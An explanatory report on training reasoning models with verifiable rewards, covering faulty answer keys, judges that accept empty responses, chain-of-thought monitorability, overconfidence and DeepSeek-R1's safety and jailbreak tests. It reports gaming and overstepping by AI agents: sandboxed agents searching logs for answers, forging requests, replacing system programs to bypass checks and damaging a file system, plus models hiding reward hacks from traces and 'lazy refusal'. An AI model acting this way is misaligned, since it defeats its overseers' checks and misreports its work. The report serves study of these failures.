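Supervised fine-tuning on a wrong example raises the probability of the example's text, including the mistake, even if the model would never have made that mistake itself. Unlike a wrong answer key in reinforcement learning, however, the example doesn't cause the model's own correct answers to be marked as failures. It is also only one example among many, about 800,000 in R1's case.

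A wrong key has this direct effect only if at least one attempt matches it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong key "active" if the model can produce the matching answer and "inactive" if it cannot. With an inactive key, all 16 attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model gives the false answer 10 per cent of the time, about 81 per cent of groups will contain it.

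A random misprint in a key therefore mostly wastes computing power. A mistake that people and models both tend to make, such as forgetting a case when counting, is more dangerous. But the waste can also lower performance. When Yang and colleagues deliberately raised the share of inactive keys from 10 to 50 per cent, a small Qwen model's average mathematics score fell from 44.5 to 36.1.

The harm from a wrong answer key also depends on how often the problem is repeated in training. R1-Zero's training made only 1.6 passes through its problems, so each wrong key would have affected it only once or twice. If a developer reuses a small dataset many times, the false answer can make up a growing share of each group of attempts until every attempt gives it.

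### Mistakes in real answer keys

The best measurement of natural errors comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which examined BIRD, a popular dataset for teaching models to turn plain-language questions into SQL database queries. Each question has a reference query, and the model earns the reward if its own query returns the same results. Zhu and Kang checked 600 randomly chosen training questions and found that 372 (62 per cent) needed correcting.

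The researchers then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original questions and on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower after training on the originals. An algorithm designed to compensate for faulty rewards did not reliably help. The researchers also had to use a corrected version of the benchmark, because 161 of its 498 questions contained errors.

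This is strong evidence that ordinary human mistakes can seriously harm training, since the two training sets differed only in the corrections. The size of the loss may not carry over to other training runs, because BIRD has an unusually high error rate and the models went through the 600 questions ten times, training on each wrong key repeatedly. At lower error rates, Zhu and Kang found a small loss in mathematics when only 10 per cent of answers were deliberately made wrong, whereas Rahman and colleagues had found that most models tolerated up to 30 per cent.

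Mathematics answer keys also contain mistakes. *RREDCoT* (2026) used 7,000 problems compiled from other datasets, most of which had supposedly been through some quality control. The paper reports that manual inspection found an error rate of "15", presumably per cent. The key was wrong for almost all the problems that looked easy but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution.

Developers often judge a problem's difficulty by how rarely a model's answers match the key. A wrong key makes even an easy problem look hard, so the problems they select as hardest will include a disproportionate number of wrong keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong and the model never matches them, and that it also fails 95 of the 950 problems with correct keys. About a third of the 145 problems it appears to fail will then have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the full set.

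When Alibaba chose problems for Qwen3, it kept only those where the model's answer sometimes matched the key. This filter removes wrong keys that no attempt matches, but leaves those that some attempts match, which do more harm. *RREDCoT* instead kept only problems that came with a worked solution. The solutions were not needed to teach the model the steps, but answers that came with them were evidently more trustworthy than bare numbers.

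An answer key can also be incomplete. *Spurious Rewards* tested training on wrong labels, using mathematics answers it had labelled as incorrect. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers and found that in 9.0 per cent of cases the problem had valid answers that the key did not list. After also allowing for correct answers in an unfamiliar form, they removed 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers. The rate for the whole problem collection could be lower, because this set contained only answers that had failed to match the key. The finding still weakens the earlier claim that models learn well from wrong labels, since about one label in six may have been right.

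### Correct answers that fail the check

Even when the answer key is perfect, the program that compares it with the model's answer can make mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. The answers that the programs accepted were correct more than 99 per cent of the time. But the programs also rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and 22 per cent on one of the more difficult datasets. On general science questions, one program rejected more than half of the correct answers.

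Most of these failures involve equivalent answers written in different forms. A program may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. Writing a rule for every such case takes time and expertise, and the problem grows as models improve, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

GRPO can turn these rejections into large penalties. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct but the program rejects two of them, those two receive an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. With an accurate check, the group would have had no effect on the model. The penalty applies to every token in the two rejected answers, including the sound reasoning, though the model may learn only to write its answers in the accepted form, which would do no harm.

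To recover some of the correct answers that the rules rejected, Huang and colleagues rechecked every rejected answer with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with this combined check and with rules alone. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 57.3 with the combined check and to 55.0 with rules alone. Training with the combined check took about a quarter longer.

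Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge for its task. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had failed to accept, it recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49 per cent. But the model trained with it reached only 55.6. They found that judges with this extra training could be easier for a model to fool during reinforcement learning. They detected the problem by comparing the judge's rewards with separate assessments by GPT-4o. When the two diverged, the model was earning rewards without giving correct answers.

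This result makes it harder for a developer to choose a judge using a fixed test, which contains ordinary right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning generates millions of new answers and reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so a weakness that never appears in the test can come to dominate training.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. It was writing only openings such as "Thought process:" without solving the problems. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was given the reference answer but still marked these responses as correct.

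The researchers then gave several judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
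| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, so larger size was no protection. A low rate on one set of questions was not entirely reassuring either, since o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8 per cent of the time on another. Even rare errors can affect training, because if a model cannot solve a problem and the judge accepts one empty response out of 16, that response gets the full advantage of +3.87.

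A fairly small amount of extra data fixed the fault in these tests. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judgements and retrained the judge. It then rejected nearly all the empty responses and still agreed closely with human graders on normal ones. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority of several verdicts did not help reliably. The fix covers one family of empty responses, and the researchers suggest looking at others, such as phrases that imitate checking or reflection.

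A weak judge model is riskier when it helps decide rewards during reinforcement learning than when it only helps select training examples. When DeepSeek assembled R1's 800,000 examples, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare some of Dev2's answers with reference answers. A mistake there could let a bad example through, but DeepSeek was not training Dev2 to pass this check, so Dev2 would not learn to exploit the judge's errors. Tang and colleagues ran a greater risk with Ring, because their Qwen judge helped decide the rewards during reinforcement learning.

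### How DeepSeek built its software tests

DeepSeek had to create its own tests for the problems it took from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder. It prompted DeepSeek-V2.5 to write short programs, called generators, that produced large inputs, including some meant to make slow solutions run out of time. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes the prompt.

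The example in the prompt shows why the output needed filtering. The task is to count the stretches of a string in which every letter present occurs exactly k times and neighbouring letters are close together in the alphabet. One generator makes random strings of 10,000 letters and picks k at random between 1 and 10,000. Each letter occurs only about 385 times, so k is usually too large for any stretch to qualify, and the correct count is 0. A program that always printed 0 would pass nearly all of these tests. Another generator in the same prompt repeats a single letter throughout the string, so the count is never 0 and that program would fail.

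DeepSeek discarded tests that correct submissions failed and kept those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. A random string used as test input could therefore pass this filter because it showed that a program was too slow, even if it missed other kinds of error.

This is a sensible design, and its tests are unlikely to reject a correct program. They may still accept an incorrect one, because they were selected to catch mistakes that earlier programmers made, and a model may make different ones. DeepSeek gives no error rate for the finished tests. The method also depends on human work to establish which submissions were correct. DeepSeek presumably relied on the contest sites' verdicts, which come from hidden tests that the problem setters wrote.

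### Reward hacking in practice

DeepSeek encountered reward hacking with the learned reward model that scored R1's helpfulness. Its supplement charts a run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness reward rose while accuracy on Codeforces problems fell. The chart's accuracy axis runs from 28 to 36 per cent, so accuracy fell by at most about eight percentage points.

DeepSeek attributes the decline to systematic biases in the reward model. That is plausible because the model was trained on rankings from DeepSeek-V3, which wrote its own answer to each request and then compared both candidate responses with that answer, so V3's mistakes could become the standard. But the chart alone does not prove reward hacking. Training for helpfulness might have made responses actually more helpful while making the model worse at programming. People would have to judge the responses independently to distinguish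 between these explanations.

#### Agents that look for the answer

These opportunities multiply when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through many steps with tools, for instance by reading files and running commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. One unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and DeepSeek has used the system for models from V3.2 to V4.1.

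DeepSeek's researchers report that some agents obtained answers in unintended ways. Inside the sandbox, agents searched system files and logs for leftover answers, tried to forge user requests and tried to replace a basic system program to get around checks. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried a workaround that damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents looked outside the sandbox, scanning the network and using software download services to find existing versions of the code they were supposed to write.

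An agent that copies the reference solution will pass even the best tests. The DSec paper therefore concludes that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended. Unlike errors in answer keys and judges, which reward wrong answers, copying earns the reward with a correct answer, and only the record of the agent's actions reveals it.

DeepSeek responded by blocking access to the sensitive files and internal channels, even for an agent with full administrator rights in its sandbox, and by giving each task a list of permitted network destinations. Its researchers say that these controls address only part of the problem. The paper is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but the researchers do not report how often agents found answers in these ways, and their evaluation of the system does not cover the controls.

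Some training tasks contain their own answers. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) states that two thirds of the training environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 leaked information through Git logs, the records of changes to code. If the log includes the change that fixed a bug, an agent can read the solution there. CMLKevin and Sun propose to audit such environments for Chinese laboratories and are seeking donations and investment, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

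#### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking can do more harm than wasting training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to exploit their rewards also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the original tasks. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment".

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied the effect in an environment of 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct solution fails these tests, so a model can earn the reward only by a trick, such as stopping the program before the test runs or returning the expected output without computing it. As a control, the researchers trained other models in a version with the loopholes closed.

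Models that learned the tricks became more misaligned. The researchers tried to prevent this by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping that it would then not treat a trick as a sign of bad character. This did not work. They also tried telling the model during training that the exploit was acceptable in that setting. These instructions, called inoculation prompts, largely prevented the increase in misalignment.

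Inoculation limits the spread of misbehaviour but does not stop the hacking itself, so a developer still has to repair the tests. The experiment also suggests another reason to repair them, which is that when a test wrongly rejects every honest solution, the model can earn a reward only by exploiting the test. Such tests would be a minority in ordinary training data, and the experiment does not show how many it takes to cause harm.

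### How the human work changes

Producing problems, answer keys, tests and rubrics (the criteria a model uses to judge tasks such as writing) often requires an expert. To confirm the answer to an olympiad problem, a person must solve it or follow a solution closely, so doing without worked solutions can save less work than it seems.

To repair BIRD, one researcher proposed any correction needed for each of the 600 questions and another checked it independently, repeating until the check succeeded. There were only two disagreements, which a third researcher settled. This high agreement suggests that a second reader is worth the effort. Zhu and Kang blame the original errors on the ambiguity of ordinary language and the difficulty of writing queries that depend on the contents of a database. If they are right, hiring more careful annotators would prevent only some of the mistakes.

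Few developers could check millions of tasks this way. DeepSeek says it is impractical to build all the environments its agents need by hand, and now has other agents build them. Its researchers write the rules that an environment must follow and have built a platform to check the quality of the results. According to the DSec paper, DeepSeek guards against leaked reference answers by using separate accounts for the agents that build a task and those that attempt it, and by deleting leftover data from the environment before training.

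People in this arrangement supervise the production of training tasks more than they write the tasks themselves. They can review far more material, but they are less likely to notice any single mistake, and a faulty rule or quality check can affect every environment built under it.

Other companies buy environments from outside vendors. According to CMLKevin and Sun, vendors in China supply Chinese laboratories with unreliable environments, and the laboratories assign too few people to finding the faults. They say that project leaders prefer to have senior researchers work on new capabilities and do not want to slow development. They estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. These claims rest on conversations with employees, so they are weaker evidence than the error counts for BIRD.

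Yang and colleagues repair answer keys automatically. They replace a suspect key with the model's most common answer if that answer has steadily become more frequent and has ranked first for several rounds. With half the keys inactive, this raised the small Qwen model's mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the same as its score with 10 per cent inactive. Like majority voting, the method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, and it could replace a correct key with that mistake.

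## How readable and reliable the resulting output is

Even with a perfect answer key, the reward depends only on the final answer. It doesn't depend on which language the reasoning trace is in, whether a person could follow it, or whether it shows how the model reached its answer. A response of "I don't know" is scored the same as a wrong answer. Training can therefore make the trace harder to read or less accurate about the model's reasoning, and make the model less likely to admit when it doesn't know, while the reward keeps rising.

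### Mixed languages

R1-Zero's switching between English and Chinese probably began with its pretraining text. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, V3-Base was trained mostly on text in those two languages, which "might be the cause". A model trained on both assigns some probability to a Chinese word in the middle of an English trace, and a reward for the final answer does not lower that probability. When a trace that switches languages reaches a correct answer, GRPO reinforces the switch along with the rest of the trace. To test this explanation, researchers would have to apply zero RL to base models that differ only in their mix of languages.

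A cold start does not prevent language mixing by itself. The 7-billion-parameter model on which DeepSeek tested its language reward had already learned from R1's example traces, yet without the reward it increasingly mixed languages over about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The change was modest, since the scale on DeepSeek's chart goes no lower than 86 per cent consistency. DeepSeek charts only one run with the reward and one without, so the slightly worse programming performance with the reward could be partly chance.

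Small differences in language can have large effects under GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and one has a tenth of its words in Chinese. The accuracy rewards are equal, so language alone determines the advantages. The mixed answer gets −3.87 and the others get +0.26, the same as if the mixed answer had been the only wrong one. The language reward only counts words, so a muddled trace entirely in English still gets the full language reward.

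### Whether a person can follow the trace

*R³* (2026) includes a small robotics comparison that helps separate the effects of examples and reinforcement learning on readability. Its model reasons in words about a scene and then writes an instruction for a robot. The researchers read the output of three versions of the model on the same 30 scenes. The base model followed the intended layout in only 19. In other cases it put the instruction before the reasoning, left out the label or gave no instruction. After supervised training, all 30 outputs followed the layout but were terse. Reinforcement learning then made the reasoning more deliberate and preserved the layout.

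Zero RL has no such examples to set the layout, and its traces can be illegible, but aren't always. The small Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained on one problem ended up mixing its calculation with fragments of several languages. Ring-2.5-1T-Zero wrote numbered steps that a language model preferred to other models' traces. Wang and colleagues' experiment was extreme, repeating the same problem for more than 1,000 training steps, and Ring's base model was several hundred times larger than theirs.

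A trace can also be readable but have little effect on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning verifiable and how much the trace affected the final answer as small Qwen2.5 and Llama models trained on a range of tasks. Some traces became clearer with training. But all three additional models tested, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, scored low on both measures during training, and the smallest finished with low scores on most tasks.

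On an easy task, low causal importance may be harmless, because a model that can answer at once does not need the trace. It does mean that a reader should not take the trace for a record of how the model found the answer. The researchers tried adding one of the measures to the reward:

R = reward for the final answer + α · S

Here S is 1 if GPT-4o-mini accepts the trace and 0 otherwise, and α sets its weight. In another version, they divided the trace into ten equal segments, measured how much each affected the answer, and rewarded the average effect. The version with GPT-4o-mini needs no human labels, but the model might learn to fool the judge during training. GPT-4o, an older related model, accepted a tenth of the empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

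### Whether the trace mentions what drove the answer

Rahman and colleagues called a trace faithful if it logically supported the answer. Researchers more often use the word for a trace that reveals what produced the answer. For example, if a model takes the answer from a hint and then writes a sound derivation of it, the trace is faithful only in the first sense.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note pointing to one of the options. When they changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Further training with outcome rewards raised the share at first, but it levelled off below 30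 per cent. R1's result does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because R1 had learned to write traces from edited examples.

Later work has tested whether a second model, called a monitor, can use the trace to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, includes tests modelled partly on Anthropic's. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, calculates a score as

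share of bad cases the monitor catches × share of good cases it correctly clears

A monitor's score is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. One that catches 80 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good cases. OpenAI found that longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not materially lower the score. Reinforcement learning often lengthens traces, so it may help a monitor in some cases.

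Rewarding the trace directly may also make a model less likely to mention its reward hacks. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward could depend on the trace. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

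Rewarding only the final answer has the advantage of giving the model no direct reason to hide anything in its trace. The attempts to make R1 pleasant and safe reduced that advantage somewhat. The language reward is probably not much of a concern, since a model can satisfy it without leaving anything out. But the safety reward model read the trace as well as the answer, so it could have taught R1 to omit incriminating reasoning.

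Developers do not always know whether the reward they used depended only on outcomes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that, during some training of recent OpenAI models, the graders that set the reward mistakenly had access to the traces. Anthropic had made the same error. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Even so, the traces of a finished commercial model may not show what outcome rewards do alone.

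### The separate effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives the best available account of where these changes come from. It studies two abilities that can make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing a trace, which leaves a monitor less to read. The other is controlling the trace, for instance by keeping a subject out of it when asked.

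Pretraining mainly affects the first ability. Researchers measure the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability of the correct next token )

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out a reasoning trace, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation does not show that better prediction is the cause. But it does suggest that traces could become less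 informative even if developers stopped using reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second ability, control over the trace. Both methods matter for models trained with few human-written solutions, because developers now routinely use other models' traces for the cold start. However, OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that control over the trace fell quickly as models received more post-training (all the training after pretraining). The results may differ because the studies used different models and kinds of training. Together, they do not establish a general rule that more reinforcement learning makes a trace less trustworthy.

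OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, already reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, likewise reports that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening. These findings concern finished models, which combine better pretraining with many kinds of later training.

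Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss without human labels. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that increases the mutual information between the trace and the output. For a given prompt, this is

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model is equally likely to approve or reject an application, the uncertainty is one bit. A trace that always reveals the decision has one bit of mutual information with it, and a trace unrelated to the decision has none.

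The method restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with degraded traces. It also helped models whose traces were intact, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour. High mutual information does not guarantee that people can understand a trace, because a trace written in a private code could predict the output just as well. That monitors predicted better is evidence that the traces did not become such a code, at least for the models used as monitors.

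### Guessing and overconfidence

The usual reward also encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with probability p of answering correctly has an expected reward of p for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know". Guessing is therefore the better choice even with a one per cent chance of being right. This may lead to useful attempts at a mathematics problem, but it leads to an invented date when the model is asked for a person's date of birth.

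Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this kind of training often has side effects, which they call the "RLVR tax". To measure two of these effects, they gave factual questions to models before and after reasoning training. They counted the questions each model did not attempt, then compared accuracy on the questions that every model in a family attempted.

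They also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) · | accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ |

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model whose stated confidence is always 90 per cent but whose answers are right 40 per cent of the time has an error of 0.5. The number of questions differs between families, so the counts below can be compared only within a family.

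| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B model fine-tuned on R1's traces | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B model trained with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B model fine-tuned on R1's traces | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B model trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
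| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered, but reinforcement learning was not necessary for this, since fine-tuning on R1's traces had almost the same effect. A likely reason is that DeepSeek kept only correct answers when it assembled R1's reasoning examples, so a model trained on them would have seen very few admissions of ignorance. Tu and colleagues note that other kinds of reasoning training can have similar drawbacks.

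The results for overconfidence are mixed. Calibration became worse in both 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, hardly changed in the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and improved considerably in R1. Assuming both DeepSeek models were overconfident at every level, V3's average stated confidence was about 77 per cent (27.5 plus 49.6) and R1's was about 66 per cent. R1 was more accurate than V3 and less confident, but still far too confident.

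Comparing V3 with R1 cannot show what zero RL does to calibration, because R1 also had a cold start, 800,000 further examples and training on preferences, any of which could have affected its calibration. The models fine-tuned on R1's traces cannot show this either, since they had no reinforcement learning of their own. The argument about expected reward applies most directly to zero RL, since a typical run has no examples or rewards that favour admitting ignorance.

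DeepSeek's own tests of factual knowledge also gave mixed results. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, R1 answered 30.1 per cent correctly, compared with 24.9 per cent for V3. On a Chinese version, R1 scored 63.7 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for V3. The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper attributes the lower score to refusals after safety training. Refusals and invented facts have the same effect on a score that counts only correct answers.

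### Problems of measurement

This weakness can make a less reliable model look better. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. After training, it attempts all 100 and gets 34 right. Its score has risen by four points, but its wrong answers have increased from 30 to 66. Tu and colleagues call this attempt inflation and report only modest accuracy for R1 on the questions that R1 attempted and V3 did not.

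Tu and colleagues' own table shows how hard it is to choose a standard. It marks fewer unanswered questions as an improvement, although they argue that the loss of abstention is a drawback. Whether answering more questions is good or bad depends on whether the model knew the answers. Confidence is also ambiguous, because the table uses the confidence that each model stated, but elsewhere they calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. A model could be well calibrated by one measure and badly by the other.

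Similar problems affect reported gains in accuracy. Developers often allow a trained model more attempts than its base model, or use different prompts and versions of a test. When Tu and colleagues reran several models under the same conditions, the AIME 2024 score of STILL-3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, differed by 7.87 points from the reported 39.33 per cent. The score of another model, Polaris-7B, differed by 6.14 points. Each gap equals about two problems on the 30-problem test. Tu and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence that scores are sensitive to test conditions, and accept that RLVR improves performance on tasks with checkable answers.

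They propose that developers report results using equal numbers of attempts, include the variation between runs, and track calibration and abstention alongside accuracy. They also ask developers to test any language model used as a judge, to check for contamination, and to test instruction following separately if the reward does not cover it. Models trained on a few checkable instructions often fail on unfamiliar ones, though training with verifiable rewards can also improve instruction following.

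### Rewards for admitting ignorance

The simplest remedy is to give "I don't know" its own reward. If "I don't know" earns a, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model maximises its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than a. With a set at 0.3, it should answer when p is above 30 per cent. If a wrong answer earns −w instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + w) / (1 + w). A program can detect "I don't know", so this requires no new worked solutions or rankings.

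*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for declining to answer on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Higher rewards made models more cautious but less accurate overall, so developers have to decide how many correct answers they would give up to avoid a wrong one.

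In practice, a fixed reward for refusing can fail badly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before answering. Without a cold start, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. In a group with 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single correct answer would get in its place. The small size of the reward makes no difference because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the reward.

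If one of the 15 wrong answers were correct instead, the group's average would rise to about 0.066, and the refusal would have a slightly negative advantage. A model can therefore learn to refuse everything if it seldom succeeds, or never to refuse if it often does. The study found both extremes when it changed the training questions instead of the reward. Without a cold start, the refusal rate reached 52.2 per cent, which the study calls "lazy refusal". After a cold start, the model became overconfident and tried to answer even unanswerable questions. SFT on examples of refusal was not enough either, as refusal rates stayed at around 10 to 13 per cent.

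Other researchers try to reward abstention only when it is appropriate. *KARL* (2026) bases its reward on the limits of the model's knowledge, partly to avoid the large sets of human preferences that earlier methods needed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train models to abstain in a calibrated way and to give a clarification after refusing. Supervised examples may still help prepare models for reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, carefully applied training on examples of abstention helped models decline more of the questions they should.

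## Safety tests of DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

DeepSeek-R1 gave more unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3 in DeepSeek's own tests, even though R1's last training stage included safety training. Outside evaluators also found R1's refusals weak, but they disagree about whether V3's were better.

### DeepSeek's own questions

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes a safety report. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek added safety details in response to peer reviewers. By the time Nature published the paper, eight months after R1's release, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times.

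For the main test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, including racial discrimination, cybercrime and academic dishonesty. They translated these into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. A safe response had to engage with the question and warn of the risks, which DeepSeek preferred to a bare refusal. In a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched human judgements more than 95 per cent of the time.

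DeepSeek also randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, prompts meant to stop a model from refusing. The table gives percentages of all responses, and the remaining responses were safe.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
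| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

On plain questions, R1 gave about 85 more unsafe answers than V3, too many to explain by chance. The two models did about equally badly on discrimination, where 19.7 per cent of R1's answers and 20.3 per cent of V3's were unsafe. R1 did much worse on illegal behaviour (28.9 against 17.3 per cent) and on harm to people (32.5 against 17.5 per cent). With the filter switched on, R1's unsafe share on illegal behaviour falls to 6.6 per cent, and only then is DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well true.

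Jailbreaks widened the gap enormously. V3's unsafe share roughly doubled, while R1's more than tripled and its refusals almost disappeared.

DeepSeek then translated its questions into 50 other languages, using only a sample for the less common languages, which made 9,330 questions in total. It gave each response five points if it was safe, four if it was a refusal and none if it was unsafe. Without the filter, R1 earned 74.2 per cent of the possible points and V3 earned 75.3. Scored the same way, the Chinese and English results give R1 about 74 per cent and V3 about 81, so V3's advantage nearly disappears in the other languages. Perhaps V3 had learned to handle such questions mainly in Chinese and English, though DeepSeek did not test this.

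### The filter and the open weights

The filter, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system, first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. If V3 finds a violation, DeepSeek withdraws R1's response. The standards cover serious harms such as weapons and cybercrime, but also lottery predictions, profanity and compliance with local policies.

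With the filter, the share of R1's responses to jailbreak attempts that were unsafe fell from 85.9 to 4.3 per cent, nearly all because the filter blocked responses. Safe answers made up 8.4 per cent of responses with the filter, compared with 12.2 per cent without it. That is acceptable for a service facing hostile users, but R1 itself was no better at recognising dangerous requests. The test used only risky questions, so it does not measure how often the filter blocks harmless responses.

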